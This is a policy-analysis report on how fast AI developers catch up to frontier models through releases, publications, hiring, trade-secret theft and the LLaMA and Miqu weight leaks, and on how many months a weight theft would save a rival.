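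But some of them would have built similar models anyway, since they were already working on related methods before o1-preview came out. Without o1, the same models might have appeared some months later, though nobody can say how many.

### What imitation cost in older industries

Economists have measured how much followers save once they can see a finished product. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a 1981 study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take.

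On average, imitating a product cost 65 per cent as much as developing it and took 70 per cent as long. The cost covered everything from applied research to the factory and the launch. So even firms that could buy the product and take it apart saved only about a third of the original cost.

Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40 per cent of the innovator's or above 90 per cent. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. In many of those cases, the innovator had better know-how from long experience with related products and processes, and patents don't disclose that know-how.

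Mansfield measures imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research, so for a follower that begins on the day of the release, imitation time equals the lag. At his average ratio, a product that took two years to develop would be imitated after about 17 months. R1's lag of 4.3 months behind o1-preview would then mean that OpenAI developed o1 in about six months. If OpenAI took longer, DeepSeek either worked faster than Mansfield's average imitator or started before o1-preview came out, and both seem likely.

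In a separate survey, published in 1985, Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon information reaches rivals. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. Leaks that slow could hardly explain how AI developers catch up within four to six months, so either information travels much faster between AI laboratories or followers manage without most of it.

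A larger survey had similar results. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 manufacturing industries how long a competitor would need to duplicate a major new unpatented product. In 89 of the 129 industries with usable answers, the typical reply was one to three years, and in only 25 was it under a year. In 85 industries, a competitor could typically duplicate an ordinary unpatented product within a year. The most common answer for the cost of duplicating a major product was 51 to 75 per cent of the original research cost, close to Mansfield's average.

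Frontier AI models are major innovations, so lags of four to twelve months are short by these standards. One reason may be that a follower can reuse its data centre for the next model, whereas a chemical company might have to build a new plant. In most industries, only three to five firms could duplicate a major product. About as many developers trained a model on GPT-4's scale within a year of its release.

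These surveys are forty years old and rely on managers' opinions. The survey by Levin and colleagues covered few start-ups because it left out firms without publicly traded securities. The figures are only a rough check on the AI lags.

### From a paper to a rival's model

A published idea can take years to come into wide use. In January 2017, Google researchers described how to build a language model with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. Google went on to publish larger versions, but many of the best-known language models of the next six years, including GPT-3, Google's own PaLM and Meta's Llama 2, still ran the whole network for every token.

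In 2023, the programmer George Hotz claimed on the Latent Space podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Mistral published the weights of its own mixture of experts that December. DeepSeek-V2, the first Chinese model to reach GPT-4's level, used the same design when it came out in May 2024, more than seven years after the idea became public.

Rivals could have read the paper at any time, but if they believed Hotz's claim, they could now pick it out of thousands as the one the best model of the day relied on. The dates don't prove that the claim prompted anyone to act, because Mistral may already have been working on its model. Still, learning which published idea works at large scale could save a follower more than another paper would.

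DeepSeek's attention method spread faster. A language model stores numbers for each earlier token to use when it processes later ones, and with long texts these numbers take up much of the chip's memory. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses them, with V2 in May 2024. Moonshot used the method in Kimi K2 14 months later, in July 2025.

Both cases are hard to compare with older research on how science spreads. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured delays through citations between scientific papers and found that the most common delay between firms was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. But a citation shows only that someone read a paper and wrote another one. A developer can try a new method long before anyone cites it, or read about it and not use it for years.

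The leaders now publish much less about how they build their models. Schneider and Hauser (2024), in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, interviewed the podcast's hosts, Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, apparently early that year. Wang said that outsiders "know less and less about what the big labs are doing". By his account:

- OpenAI had given some detail on its image models but little on its language models.
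- Google DeepMind still published many papers, though usually without the models.
- Anthropic published research on what happens inside a model, but nothing on how it built Claude.

Later releases mostly fit his description. The pseudocode for AlphaFold 3 is an exception, but that model is a tool for biologists and doesn't compete with chatbots.

Chinese developers have published more, which also helps their American competitors. DeepSeek has published its attention method and its reinforcement-learning algorithm. A method that halves the cost of training helps an American laboratory with ten times the chips just as much as it helps the Chinese developer. If the leaders publish little while the followers publish their methods, publication may now help the leaders stay ahead.

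Companies often change their policies on releasing models openly. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

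### Researchers who change employers

California doesn't enforce clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can move to a rival laboratory and use what they have learned, as long as they don't take trade secrets. Wang thought most knowledge spread between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through people, who often change employers, know each other from university or earlier jobs, and talk at parties in San Francisco.

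Ideas that spread this way can later appear in papers. Wang gives the example of the company Upstage, which in December 2023 published an idea under its own name that others in the field had already been discussing. Competitors can therefore hear of an idea before the paper on it is published.

The results of the best-known moves vary a great deal:

| Company | Where the people came from | What followed |
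|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, founded in 2021 | OpenAI | Claude 2 slightly above GPT-3.5 in July 2023; the first accepted match for GPT-4 in March 2024 |
| Mistral, founded in 2023 | Meta, including authors of the Llama paper | Better than Llama at the same size; Mistral Large five ECI points below GPT-4 in February 2024 |
| xAI, founded in 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others | Grok 3 about level with R1 in 2025, with nearly 90 times the training compute |
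| Meta, after its hiring spree of 2025 | Rival laboratories | Behind Moonshot in Interconnects' ranking of July 2026 |

Mistral is the strongest evidence that experience matters. Its founders had helped build Llama, which may explain how the company could train Mistral Large when it was nine months old. A team that had never run a large training job would probably have taken longer.

Anthropic's history is harder to interpret. Its founders left OpenAI before GPT-4 was trained, so they can't have taken its recipe with them. Fanelli cited Claude as evidence that such knowledge quickly goes out of date, because Anthropic had by then matched GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, even though its founders had left OpenAI fairly recently. Claude 3 Opus later became the first rival model to match GPT-4. The founders' general experience of building large models may have helped for years, even if specific details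 soon stopped being useful.

xAI and Meta both hired from the leaders and had plenty of chips, yet a Chinese company with far fewer chips overtook them. Epoch AI still thought in April 2026 that it was too early to judge Meta's new team. Four companies can't show what hiring achieves in general, since nobody knows how Meta would have done without its recruits. They do show that expensive recruits and a large data centre are no guarantee of catching up quickly.

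One recruit may also know too little to reproduce a frontier model. Fanelli argues that building one takes experts in algorithms, large computer systems and hardware. If Hotz was right about GPT-4's size, just loading the model would take 3.5 terabytes of memory, or more than 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Mistral's first mixture-of-experts model fitted on one. Someone who had designed part of GPT-4 would have had trouble using that knowledge at a company without that many chips and the people to run them.

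Chinese laboratories probably gain little know-how by hiring from the American leaders. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay is one likely reason, since a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Schneider suggested another reason. Researchers who return to a company without good chips can do less interesting work, so the limits on chip exports may also slow the movement of researchers.

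Epoch AI notes that spillovers between neighbouring firms probably favour the cluster around San Francisco. A laboratory in Beijing can download every paper on the day it comes out, but few of its staff socialise with researchers in San Francisco. If gossip shortens the lag, it helps American rivals most, and their lag is already short.

### When employees take files

The law distinguishes between what people remember and what they copy. Two court cases in 2026 tested this distinction, and neither shows that stolen files helped anyone build a better model.

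In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI. It claimed that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI (Qazinform, *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On 15 June she dismissed it for good because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to misuse xAI's secrets (Reuters, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*).

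Lin also held that asking a candidate about past work is not the same as inducing them to reveal trade secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. This leaves laboratories a lot of room to learn from the people they interview. But the ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether any of the employees took files. xAI has sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

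The engineers in this case left xAI for a company that was already ahead of it, so even if all of xAI's claims had been true, the secrets would have helped the leader.

The other case did involve proven theft. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to his personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the total at more than 500 files, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) puts it at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.

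Ding was looking for business in China at the time. He negotiated with one start-up and founded another, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large models. A company document from November 2023 included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the theft. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese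 entities over trade secret theft* (2026) gives the case as the reason. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's files contained know-how that stolen weights don't contain. Wang expected the skill of running very large clusters to stay with the companies that have it, because much of it applies only to one company's equipment. Zhisuan could have used Google's notes on software more easily than those on the chips Google designs for itself. Ding's lawyers argued that nobody had proved any commercial use of the material. The jury still convicted him, but the case produced no estimate of how many months the files would have saved a Chinese developer.

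### Which channel matters most?

The only direct comparison comes from Levin and colleagues, who asked managers to rate ways of learning about a competitor's technology on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
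| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent documents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The managers rated publications and hiring about equally as ways to learn about a competitor's product, and both below a firm's own research. One manager explained that using independent research to find out what a competitor has done also helps a firm's other projects. A firm's own research should matter even more for closed AI models, because developers don't license the methods behind them to rivals, and rivals who want to reverse-engineer a model can study only its outputs.

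Hiring may be more important in AI than these averages suggest, because a training recipe resembles a manufacturing process more than a product. In 43 of the 130 industries, managers rated hiring highest for learning about new processes, at 5.1 on average, and AI could well belong with these industries. Their managers also rated conversations high and publications fairly high, so the survey can't cleanly separate what people learn by reading from what they hear from others.

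Epoch AI doubts that these channels help followers very much, because knowledge flows in both directions and followers still spend heavily on their own experiments. Epoch also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology increased their research by 10 per cent. It admits that market value isn't comparable with computing power, but the effect looks far too small to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

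The objection is convincing about whether followers can overtake the leaders, but less relevant to how soon they will match a particular model. A follower that learns from the leader matches that model sooner than it would have alone, even if the leader learns just as much in return.

The release itself is the best-supported explanation for how soon followers match a model. Rivals matched GPT-4 and o1, and came close to AlphaFold 2, without a full published account of how the leader had built them. The influence of published ideas is easier to trace, but the ideas behind mixture-of-experts models and R1 were public well before rivals made full use of them. The evidence for hiring is the weakest. The strongest piece is a rumour that Anthropic had its own reasoning method working two weeks after o1's announcement, which would be easier to explain if someone there had already heard how OpenAI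 did it.

Every follower in these cases had seen the release, could read the same papers and employed people with friends at other laboratories, so nobody can tell how long catching up would have taken with only one of these advantages. The spending on experiments suggests that even with all three, a follower has to redo much of the research.

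## What did the LLaMA and Miqu leaks do to open model development?

When Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, hobbyists and small developers got a good base model about two to four and a half months before they could have lawfully downloaded a comparable one. Miqu, a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, was briefly one of the best models anyone could download. Lawful models clearly overtook it within three months, and on one common test an older model was already ahead. These leaks are the closest we have to a natural experiment on stolen weights, because outsiders suddenly held models the owners had meant to control, and much of what they did with them was public. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the leaks, so these estimates are based on lawful models released around the same time.

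### From Meta's announcement to the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It restricted the weights to non-commercial research and said it would review each application for access individually (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). LLaMA was good for its size but well behind the frontier. *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and that the largest version was competitive with PaLM, which Google had announced ten months earlier.

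On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Three days later, a developer known as shawwn told The Verge that the leaker was probably someone Meta had approved, because the shared files included a personal download link from Meta. The link still worked, so shawwn passed it on. Meta disabled the link within two hours, and shawwn then copied the weights to another server in 90 minutes. Meta also sent takedown requests, according to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, but by then too many people had copies.

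| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | LLaMA's weights appear on 4chan | 0 |
| 10 March | llama.cpp runs LLaMA on a laptop | 7 |
| 13 March | Stanford presents Alpaca | 10 |
| 30 March | LMSYS presents Vicuna | 27 |
| 4 May | SemiAnalysis publishes Google's "no moat" memo | 62 |
| 18 July | Meta releases Llama 2 for anyone to download | 137 |

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, wrote llama.cpp so that people could run the model without a data-centre chip. His program stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. For the smallest LLaMA, that takes about

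7 billion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3.5 gigabytes

instead of 14, which fits in a laptop's memory. Willison, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, compared the effect to that of the open image model Stable Diffusion. Gerganov's program did not include any weights, so users had to get their own copy from Meta or from the leak.

### What Alpaca and Vicuna showed

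LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to answer questions. shawwn guessed that a clever research group would turn it into something like ChatGPT within about a year. Stanford presented a first attempt one week later.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500, and training the smallest LLaMA on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

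That result is weak evidence that the models were equally good. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, and the judges had built Alpaca. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also found that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than OpenAI's model.

LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, made Vicuna by training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website. The training cost about $300. LMSYS had GPT-4 mark several chatbots' answers to 80 questions. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna got 638 points and ChatGPT 693, the source of the claim that Vicuna had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. In its report, *Vicuna*, LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and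 mathematics.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gave a less flattering result in June. On MT-Bench, a set of harder questions with follow-ups, Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 out of 10 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, scored 7.94. Vicuna did better in users' votes, with a rating of 1,061 to GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,130. LMSYS used the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that A beats B is

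1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

On those ratings, voters with a preference would choose GPT-3.5-turbo about 60 per cent of the time. Part of Vicuna's appeal was probably its style, as with other models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

The low prices of Alpaca and Vicuna also exclude the cost of training LLaMA. LMSYS puts the training of LLaMA-13B at 135,000 chip-hours. At shawwn's rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $270,000, 900 times what LMSYS spent training Vicuna. The 65-billion-parameter version must have taken about a million chip-hours, because it had five times as many parameters and was trained on 1.4 times as many tokens. A hobbyist could not afford the resulting bill of roughly $2 million, but a well-funded start-up could, so lawful substitutes could follow fairly soon.

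### Who needed the leak?

Stanford and LMSYS may not have needed the leak. Meta had offered the weights to academic researchers, though neither group said in its announcement how it had obtained LLaMA. The Stanford team followed Meta's licence and held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for permission to publish them. Some programmers involved with llama.cpp had also applied to Meta. Justine (2023), a contributor to the project, writes that "many of us who signed up" had trouble running the model on their own machines.

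Researchers could have built Alpaca and probably Vicuna without the leak, but few other people could have used the results, because people with approved copies of LLaMA were not free to share the weights. Every model based on LLaMA would have been limited to people Meta had approved. In practice, the leak removed this limit for anyone willing to ignore the licence.

Companies had more to lose by ignoring LLaMA's licence. The start-up Nomic had based its GPT4All model on LLaMA and found huge demand for a version that businesses could use. According to *GPT4All* (2023), Nomic therefore repeated the training on GPT-J, an older model with a commercial licence, but the new model did not beat other well-known open models. So a company that respected the licence gained little from the leaked weights. *Runaway LLaMA* objected at the time that bad actors would use the weights while conscientious researchers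 obeyed the rules.

### The Google memo

The best-known claim about the leak's effect comes from an internal Google document, whose writer Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or protection from competitors, because outsiders were improving LLaMA within weeks and for about $100 at a time. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the document on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with it.

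Much of his case rests on low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of adjusting a model. Instead of changing a large table of weights W directly, the developer leaves it alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new weights = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. One person with a gaming graphics card could train an adjustment of this size and share it without sharing Meta's files. Others could then add their own adjustments on top.

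Sernau was right that this made experiments cheap, but he overstated how good the results were. He wrote that the best open models were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He cited Koala, among others, because users preferred this LLaMA-based model or had no preference more than half the time. That counts every tie in Koala's favour. LMSYS's June ratings, which gave Koala 992 points, imply that voters with a preference would have chosen GPT-3.5-turbo over it about 69 per cent of the time. Open developers did not match GPT-4 until the spring or summer of 2024. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, according to TechYes.

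The tools written for the LLaMA models outlasted them. By 16 March, people were running another open model, BLOOMZ, on a laptop, and by the end of the month Gerganov's software also supported Cerebras-GPT, which anyone could use commercially. When Gerganov's team joined the model-sharing company Hugging Face in February 2026, Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's influence on models that people run themselves. The leak probably brought llama.cpp many more users and volunteers, but a program like it would also have been useful for models that were lawfully available.

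### How many months did the LLaMA leak save?

The community still seems to have depended on LLaMA in June, although Sernau thought Cerebras-GPT had ended that dependence in late March. Of the 26 models with downloadable weights on LMSYS's leaderboard of 22 June, 15 were LLaMA or built on it, including the six with the highest MT-Bench scores. The table below compares some of these 15 with models that had a different base. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, guessing earns 25 per cent.

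| Chat model, June 2023 | Base model | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | LLaMA | 7.12 | 59.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaMA | 6.39 | 52.1% |
| MPT-30B-chat | MPT | 6.39 | 50.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaMA | 6.00 | 47.1% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | MPT | 5.42 | 32.0% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Falcon | 5.17 | 54.7% |
| H2O's OpenLLaMA-13B | OpenLLaMA | 4.63 | 42.8% |
| OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B | Pythia | 4.32 | 27.0% |

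Without LLaMA, open developers in the spring of 2023 had to work with models like Pythia. The volunteer project Open Assistant trained both a Pythia model and a LLaMA model on its data. The LLaMA version scored 6.41 on MT-Bench and 56 per cent on MMLU, while the Pythia version scored barely above chance on MMLU. The LLaMA version was more than twice as large, but size explains only part of the gap, since the smaller LLaMA-13B scored 47 per cent on MMLU even without chat training.

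Other developers soon released better, lawful models without needing the leaked weights. Meta had trained LLaMA only on public data and described that data in its paper, so others could repeat the work. The RedPajama project published a copy of the dataset in April, and researchers in Berkeley used it to train OpenLLaMA. The start-up MosaicML released MPT-7B in early May, and the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B later that month.

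How long the leak put people ahead depends on what they wanted from the model:

| What the user wanted | Lawful substitute | Months after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Any decent small chatbot to run at home | MPT-7B-Chat, early May 2023, weaker than Vicuna-7B | 2 |
| A chatbot as good as Vicuna-13B | MPT-30B-chat, by 22 June 2023 | 3.6 |
| A base model as good as LLaMA-65B | Llama 2 70B, 18 July 2023 | 4.5 |
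| The same, if Meta had kept Llama 2 closed | Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 6 |

A reasonable middle estimate is that the LLaMA leak gave hobbyists a usable model four months early. Without it, people with small machines would have had to wait for the smaller versions of Llama 2, because MPT-30B-chat needed more than twice as much memory as Vicuna-13B. The leak gave almost nothing to university researchers who had Meta's approval to use LLaMA, or to Google and OpenAI, which had better models of their own.

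The estimate assumes that the same lawful models would have come out on the same dates without the leak. MosaicML and others could borrow training recipes and software that people had developed on LLaMA, so their chat models might otherwise have been worse or come out later. But more volunteers might have worked on lawful models if the leaked ones had not been available.

The biggest uncertainty is whether Meta would have published Llama 2 without the leak. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that Meta first fought the spread of LLaMA, then released its successor openly a few months later. Sernau called Meta the one clear winner, since it could use the improvements that outsiders made to its design. If Meta learned this from the leak, the leak saved open developers more than 4.5 months.

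*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) offers a rough way to estimate how much the leak could have changed that decision. Across 86 models, the likelihood that a developer released the weights was 10 to 11 percentage points lower for every ten points the model led the best open alternative on MMLU. In June, the best LLaMA-based model on LMSYS's list scored 7.4 points higher than Falcon. By Habibi's numbers, the leak would have made an open Llama 2 only about 8 percentage points more likely. But his figures are a correlation across many companies and can't show what persuaded Meta.

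### Did the leak speed up research?

A four-month gain measures only how much sooner people got a usable model. If the leak also led to more research, it may have sped up the development of later open models too.

Habibi looked for such an effect in the weekly activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. He excluded Meta's staff and compared the researchers with about 4,800 programmers who had worked on projects outside AI. After LLaMA came out, the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. The increase was smaller but still clear when he used only data from before GPT-4's release on 14 March.

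Habibi set out to study the effect of Meta's release, but his results can't separate it from the effect of the leak. He left out the first seven days after the announcement, so his "after" period starts on 3 March, the day the weights appeared on 4chan. The researchers were already becoming more active before LLaMA, and Habibi warns against strong causal claims. More activity on GitHub also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since some of it probably came from many people adapting the same model in similar ways.

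*Position* (2025) also calls the uptake of LLaMA a natural experiment, citing millions of downloads and more than 60 safety studies. But most of those figures cover the whole Llama family up to 2025, including the versions Meta published openly, and have no comparison group. They show that open weights are popular but don't measure how much the leak added.

### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked it. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that it was an old model Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 for a few early customers. Pre-training finished the day Mistral 7B was released in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

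Mistral did not demand Miqu's removal. Mensch only commented on the page that the uploader "might consider attribution". His comment did not license the model, and the uploader had no right to license it either, so a careful company could not build a product on Miqu.

Hobbyists were less worried. The leaked files were compressed much like the LLaMA copies on laptops, which makes further training awkward. One user converted them back to the usual 16-bit format. This couldn't restore the lost precision, but it let others adapt the model with ordinary tools. They produced Senku-70B by further training, a 120-billion-parameter version by repeating some of the layers, and Midnight Miqu, a blend for writing fiction.

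The evidence on Miqu's quality comes mostly from enthusiasts. XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* reports 74 per cent on MMLU and 84.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model understands emotions in a dialogue. The Decoder wrote that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests, and that only GPT-4 did better on one benchmark, but TechBriefly (2024) describes a test in which Miqu did not outperform Mixtral. In the statement VentureBeat quotes, Mensch calls Miqu an old model but doesn't mention Mistral Medium, the best model the company sold at the time, so the statement doesn't fully support XAGI Labs' title.

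Miqu's MMLU score compares with those of lawfully released open-weight models from the same period as follows. Except for Miqu's, the scores are rounded figures from the developers or public leaderboards, and test conditions may differ slightly.

| Model | Weights available | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 69% |
| Alibaba's Qwen-72B | 30 November 2023 | 77% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 71% |
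| Miqu | 28 January 2024 (leak) | 74% |
| Cohere's Command R+ | 4 April 2024 | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 80% |

Measured by MMLU, the Miqu leak saved no time, because Qwen-72B scored higher and had already been available for two months. Alibaba also released an updated version, Qwen1.5, a week after the leak. But many users valued Miqu for following instructions well, which MMLU doesn't measure. Command R+, a plausible substitute for those users, came out 2.2 months after the leak, and Llama 3 70B, which was clearly better, came out after 2.7 months. The leak therefore saved between zero and just under three months, mainly for hobbyists who didn't mind the missing licence.

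Miqu was a better model than LLaMA, but it mattered less because developers could already get good models legally. LLaMA was far better than earlier open models of its size, and it came in four sizes as uncompressed base models that people could train for any purpose. Developers could share data, tools and adjustments because they all started from the same models. Miqu came in one size, already compressed and trained to follow instructions, and within three months hobbyists had better models to build on.

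### Why a secret theft by a state would be different

Both leaked models were well behind the frontier. LLaMA's best version was about level with models from the spring of 2022, and Miqu at best approached GPT-4, which was ten months old when Miqu leaked. No leading laboratory had a reason to use either model, so the leaks are not evidence of how much a rival laboratory would gain from a model better than its own.

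A state would also try to keep a stolen model to itself. LLaMA's leaker gave everyone, including Meta's competitors, the same copy, so nobody gained an advantage over anyone else willing to download it. Meta could also use the improvements others made to the model. The victim of a secret theft gets no such benefit and might not discover the theft for months.

The leaked models were also barely secret. Meta was sending LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly". In both cases, someone with permission to use the weights seems to have passed them on. A state that wants an unreleased frontier model would have to break into a guarded network or recruit an insider.

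LLaMA's history is more useful as evidence of how quickly outsiders can put a copy to work. The model ran on laptops after a week and was a fairly good chatbot after less than four weeks. A state's engineers would have far better hardware than those hobbyists, but a frontier model is much larger and may depend on software that its developer wrote for its own data centres. The engineers would also have to work in secret, without thousands of volunteers finding one another's mistakes. For example, Meta's sample code for LLaMA used such poor settings that many people on Twitter thought for several days that the model was bad, until shawwn corrected the settings and published the results.

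## How many months does a theft save once normal catch-up is subtracted?

A rival that would match a new model in six months, and needs one month to get a stolen copy running, gains five months by stealing the model on release day. It gains less the longer it waits, and nothing once five months have passed. A theft before release saves more, and the rival can keep part of the gain if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research.

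### Subtracting the dates

time saved = max(0, (R + L) − (S + d))

- R is the date on which the developer releases the model.
- L is the lag, the number of months from the release until the thief would have had an equally good model without stealing it.
- S is the date on which the thief has a complete copy of the weights.
- d is the delay until the copy is usable.

R + L is the date of the unaided match, and S + d is the date the copy starts to be useful. If the second date is later, the subtraction gives a negative number, which the formula sets to zero because a thief who already has a substitute can ignore the copy.

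With L = 6 and d = 1, and counting months from the release:

| Theft | Copy usable | Unaided match | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months before release | Month −3 | Month 6 | 9 months |
| On release day | Month 1 | Month 6 | 5 months |
| Three months after release | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| Six months after release | Month 7 | Month 6 | 0 |

The early thief has the model for three months before the first customer does, and for six months afterwards. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls internal models particularly valuable targets for this reason. But d may be longer for internal models, because an early copy can lack post-training. For example, a copy of GPT-4 taken in August 2022 would have lacked it.

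The developer's paying customers can do anything its service allows without any lag, so L has to measure the time until the thief could otherwise do the specific thing it wants, such as running the model without safeguards or in a country the developer doesn't serve.

A thief may also have to choose which model to steal. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, Chinese spies think they may be able to steal an American company's weights only once, because the company would notice and tighten its security. They could take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one. The formula gives the same saving for either model if L and d are the same, so the reason to wait is that five months with a better model may be worth more. In the story, China waits and gets Agent-2, while Russia waits too long and fails.

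The formula covers a single theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if nobody can stop well-resourced states from stealing weights, a leader is unlikely to get very far ahead, because skilled competitors can always catch up by stealing them. A thief who could take every new model on release day would stay one month behind instead of six.

### Why the average lag isn't enough

Nobody knows the lag, L, in advance, and putting its average into the formula can underestimate the average saving. Suppose L is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 months, and the thief needs four months to get the copy working. A theft on release day then saves 0, 2 or 8 months, or 3.3 on average. Using the mean lag of 7 months gives only 7 − 4 = 3, because it counts the three-month lag as a loss of one month instead of a saving of zero.

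If d is one month, both calculations give six months, because the copy is ready before the earliest match. They differ more for late thefts. Suppose the slower thief, with d = 4, takes the model three months after release, so the copy works in month 7. Calculated from the mean lag, the saving is zero, but there is one chance in three that the theft saves five months, so the expected saving is 1.7 months.

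The general rule is to add up, over all the time after the copy works, the chance that the thief would still have had no match:

expected time saved = ∫ P(L > x) dx, from x = S + d − R upwards

In the release-day example, that chance is two in three from month 4 to month 6 and one in three from month 6 to month 12, so the sum is 2 × ⅔ + 6 × ⅓ ≈ 3.3 months.

Real lags vary about as much. Epoch AI measured Chinese lags of 4 to 14 months, so with d = 4 a theft would have saved between zero and ten months. Scaling01 gave a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months for Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's level, which implies a saving of 5 to 10 months. The forecast range is too narrow because scaling01 based it on a single estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview's ECI, but thinks the score could be anywhere from 158 to 166.

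### Which lag fits which thief

To catch up without a theft, a rival frontier lab has to wait for its own next model. Google passed GPT-5 after 103 days, and the leaders still overtake one another often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

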